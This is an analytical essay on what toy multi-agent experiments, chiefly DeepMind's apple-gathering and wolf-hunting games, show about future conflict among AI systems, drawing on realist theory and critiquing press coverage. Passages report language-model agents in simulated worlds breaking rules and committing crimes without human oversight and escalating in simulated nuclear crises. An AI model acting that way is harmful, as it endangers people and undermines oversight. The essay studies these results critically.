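# What Toy Multi-Agent Aggression Experiments Can and Cannot Show About Conflict Among Future AI Systems

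## What is inferred from small experiments about conflict among AI systems?

Researchers study conflict among artificial agents by putting two or more programs into a shared setting, giving each its own aims, and recording what they do to one another. Most of these are toy experiments, which keep a few features of a problem and deliberately leave out the rest. In the best known, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, let two agents gather apples on a small grid and gave each a beam that could temporarily knock the other out of the game (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). The agents fired more often when apples were scarce. Later experimenters have had language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, run simulated towns or nuclear crises.

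The press presented these results as forecasts. ScienceAlert took the apple game as a warning to build future robots carefully, and Quartz's *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* added that more intelligent networks turn aggressive sooner when aggression is rewarded. Desmarais (2026) interpreted experiments with language models the same way in a Euronews article about five simulated worlds run by the company Emergence AI, reporting that AI agents without human oversight can slide quickly into rule-breaking and collapse. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, disagreed with such readings. He wrote that the apple game shows "nothing at all", because machines learn what people teach them, and people who don't want agents to shoot shouldn't give them guns.

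The inference from these experiments to future AI systems is more reasonable than the headlines suggest. A careful version rests on the situation that apple-gathering agents and future AI systems share, so the systems themselves need not be alike. The DeepMind agents earned 1 for an apple and nothing for a hit. They had no grudges and no evolutionary history of fighting, yet they fired at each other, and did so more when scarcity made it worthwhile. On this argument, the cause lies in a situation where rivals want the same thing, can harm each other and have no authority above them to keep order. Advanced AI systems may well meet in such situations, and if they are good at achieving their goals, they will turn to aggression as the simple agents did. Waltz (1988) makes a parallel argument about human groups in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*. Tribes, petty principalities, empires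 and street gangs have all fought, so their internal characteristics can't fully explain why, and the same reasoning could extend to software.

Some of the support for this does not come from experiments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (an AGI is an AI with broadly human capabilities) points out that agents may fight even though they would like to commit to peace. An agent that expects its rival to become much stronger soon may attack now, because the rival cannot credibly promise restraint. Goldstein (2025) applies the same reasoning to war between AI and humans.

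Written out, the inference has four steps:

1. In the experiment, agents attacked one another.
2. They did so because of a structural feature of their situation, such as scarcity or the lack of any authority.
3. Future AI systems will face that feature.
4. They will respond to it in the same way.

Any one of these steps can fail while the others hold. Step 1 depends on the measure used, which in the apple game was how often agents fired the beam, including shots at nobody. Step 2 is a causal claim. To support it, an experimenter has to vary the situation while keeping the agents alike, and then swap the agents while keeping the situation the same. Step 3 is a forecast about the world, which no game can provide. Loukides's objection has some force against step 3, since people will decide which "guns" AI systems get. It is weaker against step 2, because DeepMind's team supplied the beam but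 no reward for using it, and the supply of apples still changed how often the agents fired.

### Two kinds of agent

Step 4 depends on what is doing the responding, and the experimenters have used two very different things.

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that repeats a short loop. It receives an observation (in the apple game, a small coloured picture of the grid around it), picks an action (step, turn, fire, stand still) and receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy is the mapping from observations to actions. Nobody writes the policy by hand. It starts out random, and training adjusts it so that the agent accumulates more of this sum:

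r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. At DeepMind's default of 0.99, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. At 0.9 it would count for about 0.00003, and an attack whose reward comes only after a long delay would have almost no value.

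DeepMind's agents learned by trial and error. Each agent keeps an estimate of the discounted future reward for every action in every situation. After each action, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next situation. At the start of training the agent acts at random, so it tries every action, including firing the beam. By the end it takes the action with the highest estimate about nine times in ten, so it keeps firing if the estimates for firing are high.

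In this procedure, each agent treats its rival as part of the environment and does not reason about what the rival is thinking. Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises from habit, not deliberation. This is a reason to doubt that the agents' use of the beam reflects suspicion or deterrence.

A language-model agent's habits are formed before the game begins. Developers train a large network to predict enormous quantities of text, then train it further to be a useful assistant. The experimenter describes a role and a situation in words, lists the permitted moves and asks for a choice. A program turns the answer into a move, reports the result and asks again. The network usually doesn't change during play. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models as military decision-makers, draws the same contrast between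 "RL-trained models" in a variant of the board game Diplomacy and off-the-shelf language models cast as nations.

This matters a good deal for step 2. If a DeepMind agent fires its beam, the explanation must lie in the apples, the beam and the learning procedure, because the agent has never encountered anything else. If a language model escalates, its situation is only one possible explanation. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a model playing "Premier Beta" appealed to the premier's reputation for refusing to be intimidated. Many novels and memoirs contain premiers like that. The model may have been responding to the balance of forces or writing the next line for a character, and the move alone doesn't show which.

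### Greed and fear as payoffs

Much of the reasoning about these experiments goes back to a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff called R (reward). If both defect, each gets P (punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker).

Leibo and colleagues call such a game a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of "greed" (T > R) or "fear" (P > S) holds. The third inequality means that steady cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. Greed means that a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one, and fear means that a player facing a defector does better by defecting too. Both terms refer only to the order of payoffs, not to what a player feels.

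| Game | R | T | S | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection yields more whatever the other player does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). In the Stag Hunt, the better choice depends on p, the chance that the other player cooperates. Cooperating yields 4p on average and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above one half. Two players who both prefer peace and bear each other no malice can still end up defecting if each thinks the other will probably defect.

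In a game of a thousand steps, cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies rather than single actions. The four payoffs are the long-run rewards agents receive when they play those policies against each other.

### What realists assume

Realist theories of international relations derive rivalry among states from anarchy and the wish to survive. Anarchy here means the lack of an authority that can enforce agreements, rather than disorder. Waltz assumes that states live in anarchy and want at least to survive. Each must therefore provide for its own security in a world with many real and apparent threats. On his account, a state of war exists even if every state seeks only its own safety.

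John Mearsheimer, the best-known critic of Waltz within realism, thinks these two premises are not enough. In an interview published in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), he says that states which only want to survive have no reason to fear each other, because neither premise gives any of them an aggressive intention. He adds the assumptions that states can never be certain of each other's intentions and that all of them have some capacity to attack, the second of which he takes to be implicit in Waltz. He also assumes that states act rationally, which Waltz rejects. His theory depends heavily on the uncertainty about intentions, and he says it would be fatal to the theory if somebody showed that states can communicate their intentions to each other.

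Waltz and Mearsheimer also disagree about how much power a frightened state should want. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* frames the question as whether states satisfice or maximise. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009) interprets Waltz, a defensive realist, as arguing that sensible states seek an "appropriate amount of power", because a state that grabs too much drives the others into a coalition against it, and wars of conquest seldom benefit the conqueror. Mearsheimer's own offensive realism assumes that states cannot know each other's future intentions. The safest state is then one so strong that nobody dares attack it, and states compete for advantage even when they would rather be left alone.

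Evidence for defensive realism would be weaker agents joining forces against a strong one. A two-player game can't produce that because there is no third agent to form an alliance with. Beam fire between two apple-gathering agents is compatible with offensive realism, but it is just as compatible with competition for apples that has nothing to do with security.

Both theories draw on the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines this as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever Britain intended. Jervis thinks the loss from being exploited, S in the table, drives the dilemma most strongly. The arithmetic of the Stag Hunt supports this. If S falls from 0 to −10 and the other payoffs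 stay the same, the probability that the other player cooperates must be above 11/12, rather than 1/2, for cooperation to be the better bet.

But Jervis also gives reasons why anarchy need not lead to much fighting. If defence is easier than attack, states can protect themselves without seriously endangering their neighbours, and if they can't conquer each other at all, anarchy becomes "relatively unimportant". Fighting is also less likely if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. An experimenter who gives agents a beam but no shield has therefore largely determined in advance whether they will fight.

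### Which premises carry over to artificial agents

Realists disagree about how widely their theory applies. When interviewers asked Mearsheimer about Al-Qaeda, he refused to adapt the theory to actors other than states because he thought it would lose its analytical power. Waltz's list of tribes and street gangs suggests that it applies more widely, though he grants in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumes have changed.

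Anarchy and the capacity to harm are features of a situation, so they could hold for agents of any kind. Step 3 is the claim that they will hold for AI systems, which isn't obvious. An AI system runs on hardware that somebody owns, and usually an operator can switch it off and a court has jurisdiction over the operator. Two such systems may compete hard without being in anarchy. Uncertainty about intentions depends partly on the situation, which affects what the agents can observe, and partly on whether the agents are built so that others can read their aims.

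The wish to survive is an assumption about the agents. DeepMind's agents got no reward for staying in the game itself. Staying in mattered only because an absent agent can't collect apples. A language model may have the wish because the prompt assigns it, or may act it out because characters in stories usually have it. A reasonable counterargument is that almost any goal is easier to pursue for an agent that still exists, so survival is useful even to an agent that was not given it as a goal. This argument works for agents whose goals reach far enough into the future, which is also an assumption about the agents. In reinforcement learning, the designer sets how far ahead they look with the discount factor γ.

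Rationality belongs in the same category, and on this point learned agents fit Waltz's theory better than Mearsheimer's. Waltz relies on selection, in which actors that follow successful practices rise and the others fail. Trial-and-error training resembles that process more than it resembles a statesman's calculations, although training changes an unsuccessful policy, while world politics may ruin the state that follows one.

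Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, shows how much the assumptions about agents can carry. He restates realism for abstract "agents" in six postulates. Some describe the situation, for example that destroying power is more effective than building it and that agents keep meeting. Two describe wants: agents prefer others weak, and they want more power for themselves. He combines the wants in one formula,

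uᵢ = sᵢ^α / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²), with α > 2,

where sᵢ is agent i's power and the denominator adds up the squares of everyone's. A low α favours cutting rivals down. A high α favours growth, which takes cooperation. The rules by which power moves between agents stay the same throughout, so a single number describing what the agents want can tilt them towards attack or towards trade. Poulshock says openly that he chose his parameter values because they seemed to produce the behaviour he was after.

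The language-model experiments give some reason to think that this matters in practice. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) presents such games as a direct test of how these agents respond to the structural features emphasized in international-relations theory. In the crisis games of *AI Arms and Influence*, however, the same structural conditions led to radically different outcomes depending on which models were playing. Fortune (2026) reports a similar spread in Emergence AI's worlds, with no crimes in the one run by Claude, and 183 crimes and extinction within four days in the one run by Grok. Each model had only one run, so luck could explain some of the gap. Still, if models released within a year or so of each other behave this differently under the same rules, step 4 can't rest on structure alone, and anyone who takes it has to specify which agents they mean.

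## What did DeepMind's apple-gathering agents do, and why?

For a 2017 paper, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind built two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, and varied first the rules and then the agents. The agents are tiny by present standards, which makes the causes of their behaviour easier to find. In Gathering, the apple game, one can trace how an agent that gets no reward for harming its rival learns to shoot at it.

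### The rules of Gathering

In Gathering, the apple game, a player earns a reward of 1 for each apple it reaches, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of frames. Players can fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice is "tagged" and out of the game for a fixed number of frames. Tagging itself earns no reward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the agents trained for 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes.

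At each step an agent picks one of eight actions, only one of which is a shot. Its only input is a picture 16 squares deep and 21 wide, which covers the 15 squares ahead of it and 10 on either side. The picture shows the agent as a blue square and its rival as a red one. A neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each takes in the picture and estimates the discounted future reward for each of the eight actions.

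Leibo told Bloomberg, in a story that TechCentral carried, that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer anything about the other agent's intent. An agent can learn to fire whenever a red square is in line with it, but it can't retaliate or return a favour, because its network stores no earlier images and so, a few steps later, has no record of what the red square did.

A hit earns no reward, so an agent learns to aim through the apples it collects afterwards. Early in training it acts at random and occasionally hits its rival twice. The rival's red square then vanishes from the picture, and for a while the agent collects more apples than usual. This raises its estimates of future reward for pictures without a red square. The learning rule ties the estimate for each action to the best estimate for the next situation, so the estimate for the shot that removed the rival rises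 too. Over many repetitions, the increase spreads back to the first hit, and then to the turn that brought the rival into line.

### How shots became "aggressiveness"

Leibo and colleagues measured how hostile a learned policy was by counting how often an agent fired its beam and dividing by the time both agents were in play. They call this rate "aggressiveness." Without the division, an agent that tagged its rival early and then gathered alone for hundreds of steps would look peaceful.

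The measure is still crude. At the end of training, one action in ten is random, and one random action in eight is a shot, so an agent whose estimates never favoured the beam would still fire about 12 times in a 1,000-step episode. It is also unclear from the published description whether shots fired while the rival is away are counted. If they are, longer absences raise the rate even when nobody's behaviour changes. An agent that fires 100 times scores 0.2 if both players are present for 500 steps, but 0.4 if they are present for only 250.

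The team varied how many frames an apple takes to grow back and how many frames a tagged player stays away. They call the second quantity "conflict-cost", which can mislead, because a long absence hurts the tagged player but benefits the player that stays. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a tagged rival stayed away longer. The differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

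Agents were trained separately in each setting, so an agent in a scarce world had never experienced a plentiful one, and no agent changed its behavior in response to seeing its apples run low. The finding compares populations of agents trained under different rules. This is good evidence that scarcity caused the extra shooting, since the learning procedure was the same in every setting and only the rules differed. It is much weaker evidence of how an already trained agent would react to a sudden shortage.

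### Why a shot pays when apples are scarce

How much an agent gains by removing its rival depends on whether the rival was taking apples the agent could have picked itself. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers rather than results from DeepMind's experiment.

Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, because it has to walk between apples. Lining up the rival and hitting it twice takes 10 steps, during which the agent picks nothing. The rival then stays away for 50 steps. When there are too few apples for both, the two agents split them evenly.

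| Invented numbers | Scarce apples | Plentiful apples |
|---|---|---|
| New apples per step on the whole map | 0.2 | 2 |
| Apples per step for each agent, rival present | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Apples per step for one agent, rival away | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Extra apples from 50 steps alone | 5 | 0 |
| Apples lost during 10 steps of aiming | 1 | 5 |
| Net result of tagging | +4 | −5 |

When apples are scarce, the rival takes half of what the agent could have had, so the agent gains 5 apples and loses 1 by sending it away. When apples are plentiful, the agent is already picking as fast as it can walk. Removing the rival frees apples that it has no time to pick, and it loses the apples it could have picked while aiming. Leibo and colleagues give this reason for why their agents were peaceful in the richest settings, where apples grew back faster than a single agent could collect them.

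The same reasoning fits in one line. Let a be the rate of picking alone, b the rate with the rival present, N the length of the absence and k the time spent aiming. Tagging pays when

N(a − b) > kb.

A longer absence makes the left side bigger, which fits the finding that agents fire more when removal lasts longer. But if a equals b, the left side is zero however long the rival stays away. With the invented numbers, tagging stops paying once more than about 0.83 apples appear per step. (A fixed supply is a simplification. In the game an apple starts growing back only when somebody has taken the last one.)

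If the supply falls tenfold, from 0.2 apples per step to 0.02, the net gain from tagging also falls tenfold, from 4 apples to 0.4, so extreme scarcity doesn't make an attack more profitable in apples. But an agent waiting for an apple to grow back loses almost nothing by firing in the meantime. Some of the heavy beam use in the scarcest worlds may be firing of this kind, which the beam-use rate can't separate from pursuit of the rival. In the frame chosen to illustrate the game, the blue player points its beam at the place where apples grow back while the red player approaches, which looks more like guarding a spot than hunting.

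### Working out the payoffs

The claim that Gathering is a social dilemma is a separate result. It rests on payoffs for whole policies, which nobody can read off the rules. Leibo and colleagues estimated them by making agents play each other:

1. They took agents trained with plentiful apples and short absences, which seldom fired, and labelled them cooperators.
2. They took agents trained with scarce apples and long absences, which fired a lot, and labelled them defectors.
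3. They drew agents from the two groups, matched them for one episode and recorded each agent's reward in the matching cell of a two-by-two table.
4. They repeated this until the averages settled, and did the whole thing again for each combination of apple supply and absence they wanted to test.

Most of the combinations that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. Greed is present because an agent that tags a peaceful rival gets the apples to itself. Fear is present because two agents that both tag tend to take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing a tagger gets no such time.

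The invented numbers reproduce this pattern. In this example, a round lasts 60 steps, with 10 for aiming and 50 for the tagged agent's absence. If both agents tag, each wins half of the rounds. A peaceful agent facing a tagger picks apples at its usual rate for 10 steps and is then absent for the other 50.

| Apples per 60 steps (invented) | Scarce | Plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| R: neither agent tags | 6 | 30 |
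| T: the only tagger's reward | 10 | 25 |
| S: its victim's reward | 1 | 5 |
| P: both agents tag | 5 | 12.5 |

The scarce column is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The plentiful column is a Stag Hunt, because greed no longer gives an agent a reason to fire, though fear still does. An agent gets 25 apples by tagging a peaceful rival and 30 by leaving it alone. If the rival keeps firing, the agent gets 12.5 apples if it fires back and only 5 if it doesn't. On these numbers, two agents that have both stopped firing have no incentive to start again when apples are plentiful.

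The estimated payoffs should be treated with some care because the cooperators tested in a scarce world were trained in a plentiful one, and they may do badly for reasons other than their restraint. For instance, they have had little practice at dodging a beam. An agent that refrained from firing but was good at evasion might lose much less to a tagger, and fear would then be weaker than it appears in the table. Leibo and colleagues also point out that cooperativeness comes in degrees, so they had to set thresholds and leave the policies in between unclassified.

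### Patient agents and experienced agents

The team then kept the game fixed and changed the agents. Agents with a higher discount factor fired more. The authors think this is because tagging costs time now and brings its apples later, and the effect is easy to see in the scarce example. An agent with the default γ of 0.99 values the apples it loses while aiming at about 0.96 and the extra apples afterwards at about 3.6, so it should attack. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the loss is worth about 0.65 and the gain about 0.35, so it should leave its rival alone. In the richest worlds even the patient agents learned not to attack, since there was nothing to wait for. (Patience can favour attack in other settings too, though it can also favour keeping the peace.)

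Each agent learns from a store of recent moves and their results. The team also compared stores of 100,000 and 1,000,000 moves, and agents with the larger store fired less. A larger store holds more examples of what the rival does, and the team suggests that this helps an agent avoid hits more than it helps it land them. If targets become harder to hit, aiming takes longer, k in the formula above goes up, and tagging gains the agent less.

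This explanation is plausible, but the paper offers it after the fact and reports no measurements of how well the agents aimed or dodged, which would be needed to confirm it.

### Larger networks, and the opposite result in Wolfpack

The best-known result, from the third change, is that agents with larger networks fired more. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's own post about the work (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), adds that this held at every level of scarcity tested. The second game is the reason not to conclude from this that greater ability makes agents more hostile.

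In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves and chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The researchers explain the larger reward by supposing that a lone wolf can bring down the prey but may lose the carcass to scavengers. Here they measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, so the score is 0 if the wolves always hunt together and 1 if they always hunt alone.

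The wolves cooperated more when the bonus for a joint capture was higher and when the radius was larger. Some pairs met first and then went after the prey together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before touching it. Wolfpack's payoffs, estimated as before, included cases of all three classic dilemmas: Chicken, Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma.

In Wolfpack, agents with larger networks hunted alone less often, while in the apple game they shot at their rivals more. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by arguing that a larger network helps an agent learn whichever behaviour is harder. A small network can manage collecting apples because the task hardly depends on where the rival is, but hitting a moving rival requires tracking it and turning at the right moment. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder because the wolves have to coordinate, whereas a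 lone wolf can ignore its partner.

The idea accounts for the reversal well, and it could be tested by giving the agents in Gathering a beam that aims itself. The gap in firing between small and large networks should then shrink or disappear. If the large networks still fired much more, something other than the difficulty of aiming would have to explain it. Leibo and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

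Wolfpack is also limited as evidence about aggression, because a wolf has no weapon to use against its partner. It can defect only by hunting alone, which forgoes a bonus and deprives the partner of a share. The game therefore shows that larger networks are better at joint hunting, but not that they would refrain from attacking a partner if they could. More patient wolves also defected more, as more patient gatherers did, which is puzzling because one might expect patience to help a wolf wait for its partner. The paper explains the effect only for Gathering.

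They note that the *best* peaceful way of gathering apples may need coordination too, since two agents that head for the same apple waste one agent's trip. Much more capable systems have since found coordinated ways to gather peacefully. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write programs for Gathering. Each program controlled ten agents on a larger map, and the model revised its program three times based on the results. Some of the programs divided the map into territories and never fired. Others contained elaborate combat routines. A hand-written program that sent each agent to the nearest apple and never fired collected 1.29 apples per step for the whole group, while the best programs averaged 4.59. The gap suggests that playing Gathering well depends a good deal on coordination, which the 2017 agents largely did without.

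The peaceful programs appeared when Gallego gave the models measures of equality, sustainability and peace along with the average reward, and the combat routines appeared when the feedback was only the average reward. For Gemini, though, the two kinds of feedback led to almost the same number of apples. All ten agents ran the same program, and the models were instructed to raise the reward per agent, so a program could not get ahead at anyone else's expense by shooting its own copies. This removes the incentive that drove the shooting in DeepMind's version, so the territorial programs are no evidence that capable agents with separate interests would divide the apples peacefully. They do make it hard to argue that ability alone leads to shooting in Gathering, since the outcome also depends on whether agents are rewarded for their own apples or for the group's.

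### What the headlines claimed

The press covered the experiment immediately. Most headlines used the phrase "highly aggressive", which the paper itself uses to describe the policies that agents learned when apples were scarce. The rest of the headlines' wording went further than the paper did.

Nothing in the agents corresponds to stress, though Quartz put it in its headline, as did ScienceAlert, whose story is excerpted in OODA Loop's *Google’s new AI has learned to become “highly aggressive” in stressful situations* (2017). Quartz also raised the question of AI that mimics human emotional responses. The difference between the peaceful agents and the aggressive ones was the number of frames an apple took to grow back. Leibo and colleagues write that their agents have no internal variables matching the factors psychologists study in human cooperation, such as trust and emotion. They also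 mention, as a curiosity, that negative emotions turn out to make people more cooperative, so it isn't clear that agents stressed in the way people are would have fired more. Loukides, who scorned the experiment, was right that such a program shoots only when shooting is part of an efficient strategy, never because it is scared.

An agent in Gathering can't tell that it is losing. It sees only the squares around it, not a score, and it has no memory, so it can't count apples. This contradicts the idea that the AI attacks when it "feels" it is going to lose, which comes from Burgess's (2017) WIRED story, *Google Deep Mind AI adapts to the environment it is in*. The agent also isn't in a contest, because its reward is its own apples, and ten apples are worth the same to it whether the rival has two or twenty. Gathering agents therefore shoot without the concern for relative power that the realist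 reading attributes to rivals.

Burgess also misread "costly action" as meaning that an agent gets no reward, when it refers to the time a tagged player spends out of the game. ScienceAlert repeated the line about losing and added that the agents turned aggressive as soon as the apples began to dwindle. That describes a change in behavior during a game, which is not what the experiment compared.

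A misplaced quotation did more damage. Burgess had quoted a sentence from the research paper about "the greed motivation", meaning the temptation to remove a rival and take all the apples. ScienceAlert's story and HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* presented the sentence as something Leibo had said to WIRED. The paper uses "greed" as a label for the difference between two payoffs, T and R, but in an interview, next to talk of sabotage, it sounds as if a scientist is describing a character flaw. HuffPost UK presented the whole experiment as an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines.

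The claim that smarter agents are more aggressive is the best supported, because Leibo and colleagues themselves suggest reading network size as cognitive capacity. It fairly summarizes half of the result. Quartz and TechCentral both reported that the effect was reversed in Wolfpack and included the explanation about difficulty. HuffPost UK and ScienceAlert described Wolfpack but omitted the reversal. ScienceAlert also wrote that aggression set in only when the team tried more complex networks, but the graph that Leibo and colleagues published with their post shows a difference of degree, with the larger network more aggressive at every level of scarcity.

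The Verge, in *Google's DeepMind pits AI against AI*, made a different mistake with the same graph. It reported that the cleverer AI chose aggression in all situations. But the larger network's beam use rose with scarcity, and an agent can fire more than a smaller one at every level of scarcity while still firing much less when apples are plentiful than when they are scarce. The article gave the paper's explanation correctly, including that aiming takes up time the agent could spend gathering.

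None of the reports mentioned the effect of the experience store's size, the result that most undermines the slogan. ScienceAlert explained the effect of network size by saying that more intelligent agents were better able to learn from their environment. But in Gathering, agents with ten times as much stored experience to learn from were *less* aggressive. Even without considering Wolfpack, whether "smarter" agents fight more depends on whether "smarter" means having a bigger network or more experience.

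DeepMind's publicity is partly to blame if readers picture the agents as two strategists. In their post, Leibo and colleagues say that the agents learn to behave rationally and compare them to *homo economicus*, the calculating individual of economic theory. They are more guarded in their research paper, where they describe agents of limited rationality.

In *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines* (2017), the strategy scholar Ken Payne took a more careful view. He called the game a "toy universe" and argued that its agents fight and cooperate for different reasons than people do. On his account, human cooperation grew out of war between groups. Larger groups whose members worked together beat smaller ones, and over half a million years this favoured empathy, loyalty to one's own side and a sharp sense of whom to trust. DeepMind's agents have no such history. Still, Payne expects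 that groups of AI systems will face scarce resources and possible conflict over them, and will need to work out what other agents will do.

Gathering has scarce resources and conflict, but its agents can't work out what a rival intends. This seriously weakens a realist reading of the game, because Mearsheimer's theory depends on states being unsure of each other's intentions, and an agent with no concept of intention can't be unsure of one. The payoff table does contain an incentive called "fear", since a peaceful agent loses apples to a tagger. But an agent that fires for this reason has learned a habit that was rewarded in training and doesn't suspect its rival of anything. Leibo told Bloomberg that a natural next step would be agents able to reason about each other's beliefs and goals.

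## Does the aggression persist under other rules and learning methods?

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the agents pick, and each agent learns by trial and error, with no memory of what its rival did a moment ago. If the agents' beam firing depends on either of these conditions, the finding that scarcity leads to attack applies only to this combination of rule and learning method. Researchers have since changed both the rules and the learners.

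### When apples can run out for good

A second DeepMind team, which included Leibo, kept the grid, the beam and the learning method but changed how apples grow (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*). In this commons game, an apple regrows faster on an empty spot when there are more apples within two squares of it. Regrowth takes an average of ten steps with more than four apples nearby, 20 with three or four, and 100 with one or two. With none, the spot stays bare until the episode ends. A single hit now removes a player for 25 steps, and again neither player gets any reward or penalty for it.

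An agent that picks fast keeps all the apples it picks, while everyone shares the loss when fewer grow back. One agent alone on a small map learned to leave enough apples standing. Groups did much worse at first. For about 900 episodes the agents wandered around, found no use for the beam that tags other agents, and fired it less and less. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the map. At the low point, the apples ran out about halfway through an episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. Around episode 1,500 they started tagging each other where apples were very scarce, and later in places with more and more apples. The harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level.

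Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a drop in the number of agents harvesting apples. A tagged agent can't harvest for 25 steps, so tagging keeps the number of active agents below what the map can support. When the team disabled the tagging beam, the agents used up the apples much earlier in the episode.

So these agents learned to attack when apples were scarce, as in Gathering, but they kept attacking after apples became plentiful, which happened partly because of the attacks. Someone who saw only the end of training would find aggression alongside abundance, the reverse of what Leibo and colleagues found when they compared rich worlds with poor ones. I think the two results fit together if aggression depends on how much a rival reduces an agent's food supply rather than on how many apples there are. In a rich Gathering world, a rival doesn't reduce that supply, but in the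 commons game a rival in a full patch slows the patch's regrowth, so it can be worth removing even when there is plenty to eat today.

The team scored peace by the average number of agents not sitting out. This also improves on the beam-use rate in Gathering, because shots that hit nobody don't count.

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one agent in twelve to see what it would do with the advantage. It settled in a small part of the map, drove the others off and harvested there without exhausting the stock. It collected more than the other eleven, which generally emptied the rest of the map. When all the agents had beams, the outcome depended on the layout of the walls. In rooms with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually faded if the rooms were equally rich, but if one room was richer, the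 others never caught up. With more entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage. Jervis's argument about defence suggests that rooms with a single entrance should also be calmer, but the team compared equality across these maps, not the amount of tagging.

They also estimated the value of tagging by mixing taggers and non-taggers in different proportions. Late in training, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger whatever the others did, so every agent had a reason to tag. The group did best with seven non-taggers. Some tagging helped everyone in this game, but individual incentives led to more of it than was useful.

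### Why agents that ignore each other's learning defect

The commons agents had the same small networks, learning rule and default discount factor as the Gathering agents, so the commons game tests the effect of changing the game's rules but provides little evidence about the effect of changing the learning method. The simplest setting for testing the learning method is a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated many times.

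Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, describe the usual kind of agent as a naive learner. Write θ¹ and θ² for the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V¹ for the discounted reward that agent 1 can expect. A naive learner repeats the update

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²).

Here ∇₁V¹ is the direction in which a small change to agent 1's policy raises its reward fastest, and δ is the size of the step. The calculation holds θ² fixed, although the other agent is learning too. DeepMind's gatherers used a different update that also ignored the other agent's learning.

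A short calculation shows why this tends to end badly. In the team's version of the game, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. Defecting therefore gains an agent 1 point now, whatever its partner does. But the partner's cooperation in the next round is worth 2 points. Suppose the partner responds only to the agent's last move, and is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection by a gap g. Cooperating costs 1 and brings back 2γg, so it pays only if

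g > 1/(2γ),

which is about 0.52 at the team's discount factor of 0.96. If an untrained partner's two probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap is that large in only about one case in nine. Most naive learners will therefore drift towards defection. Once one of them defects regardless of what happens, g is zero and the other has no reason to cooperate either.

Foerster and colleagues proposed a rule, LOLA, under which an agent maximises the reward it expects *after* its partner's next learning step. This adds a term to the update:

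θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V².

Here η is the size of the partner's learning step, ∇₂V¹ measures how agent 1's reward changes when the partner's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction of the partner's learning. Agent 1 gains if the partner learns to cooperate, which will happen only if cooperation is rewarded. The extra term therefore pushes agent 1 to reward cooperation and punish defection, which widens the gap g that the partner faces.

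Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Both kinds of agent are equally selfish and play under the same payoff rules.

An agent also benefits from switching to LOLA when its partner remains a naive learner. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent got −1.28 against a naive learner, while a naive learner got −1.99 against another naive learner. The LOLA agent's naive partner got −1.54, so it also gained, but by less.

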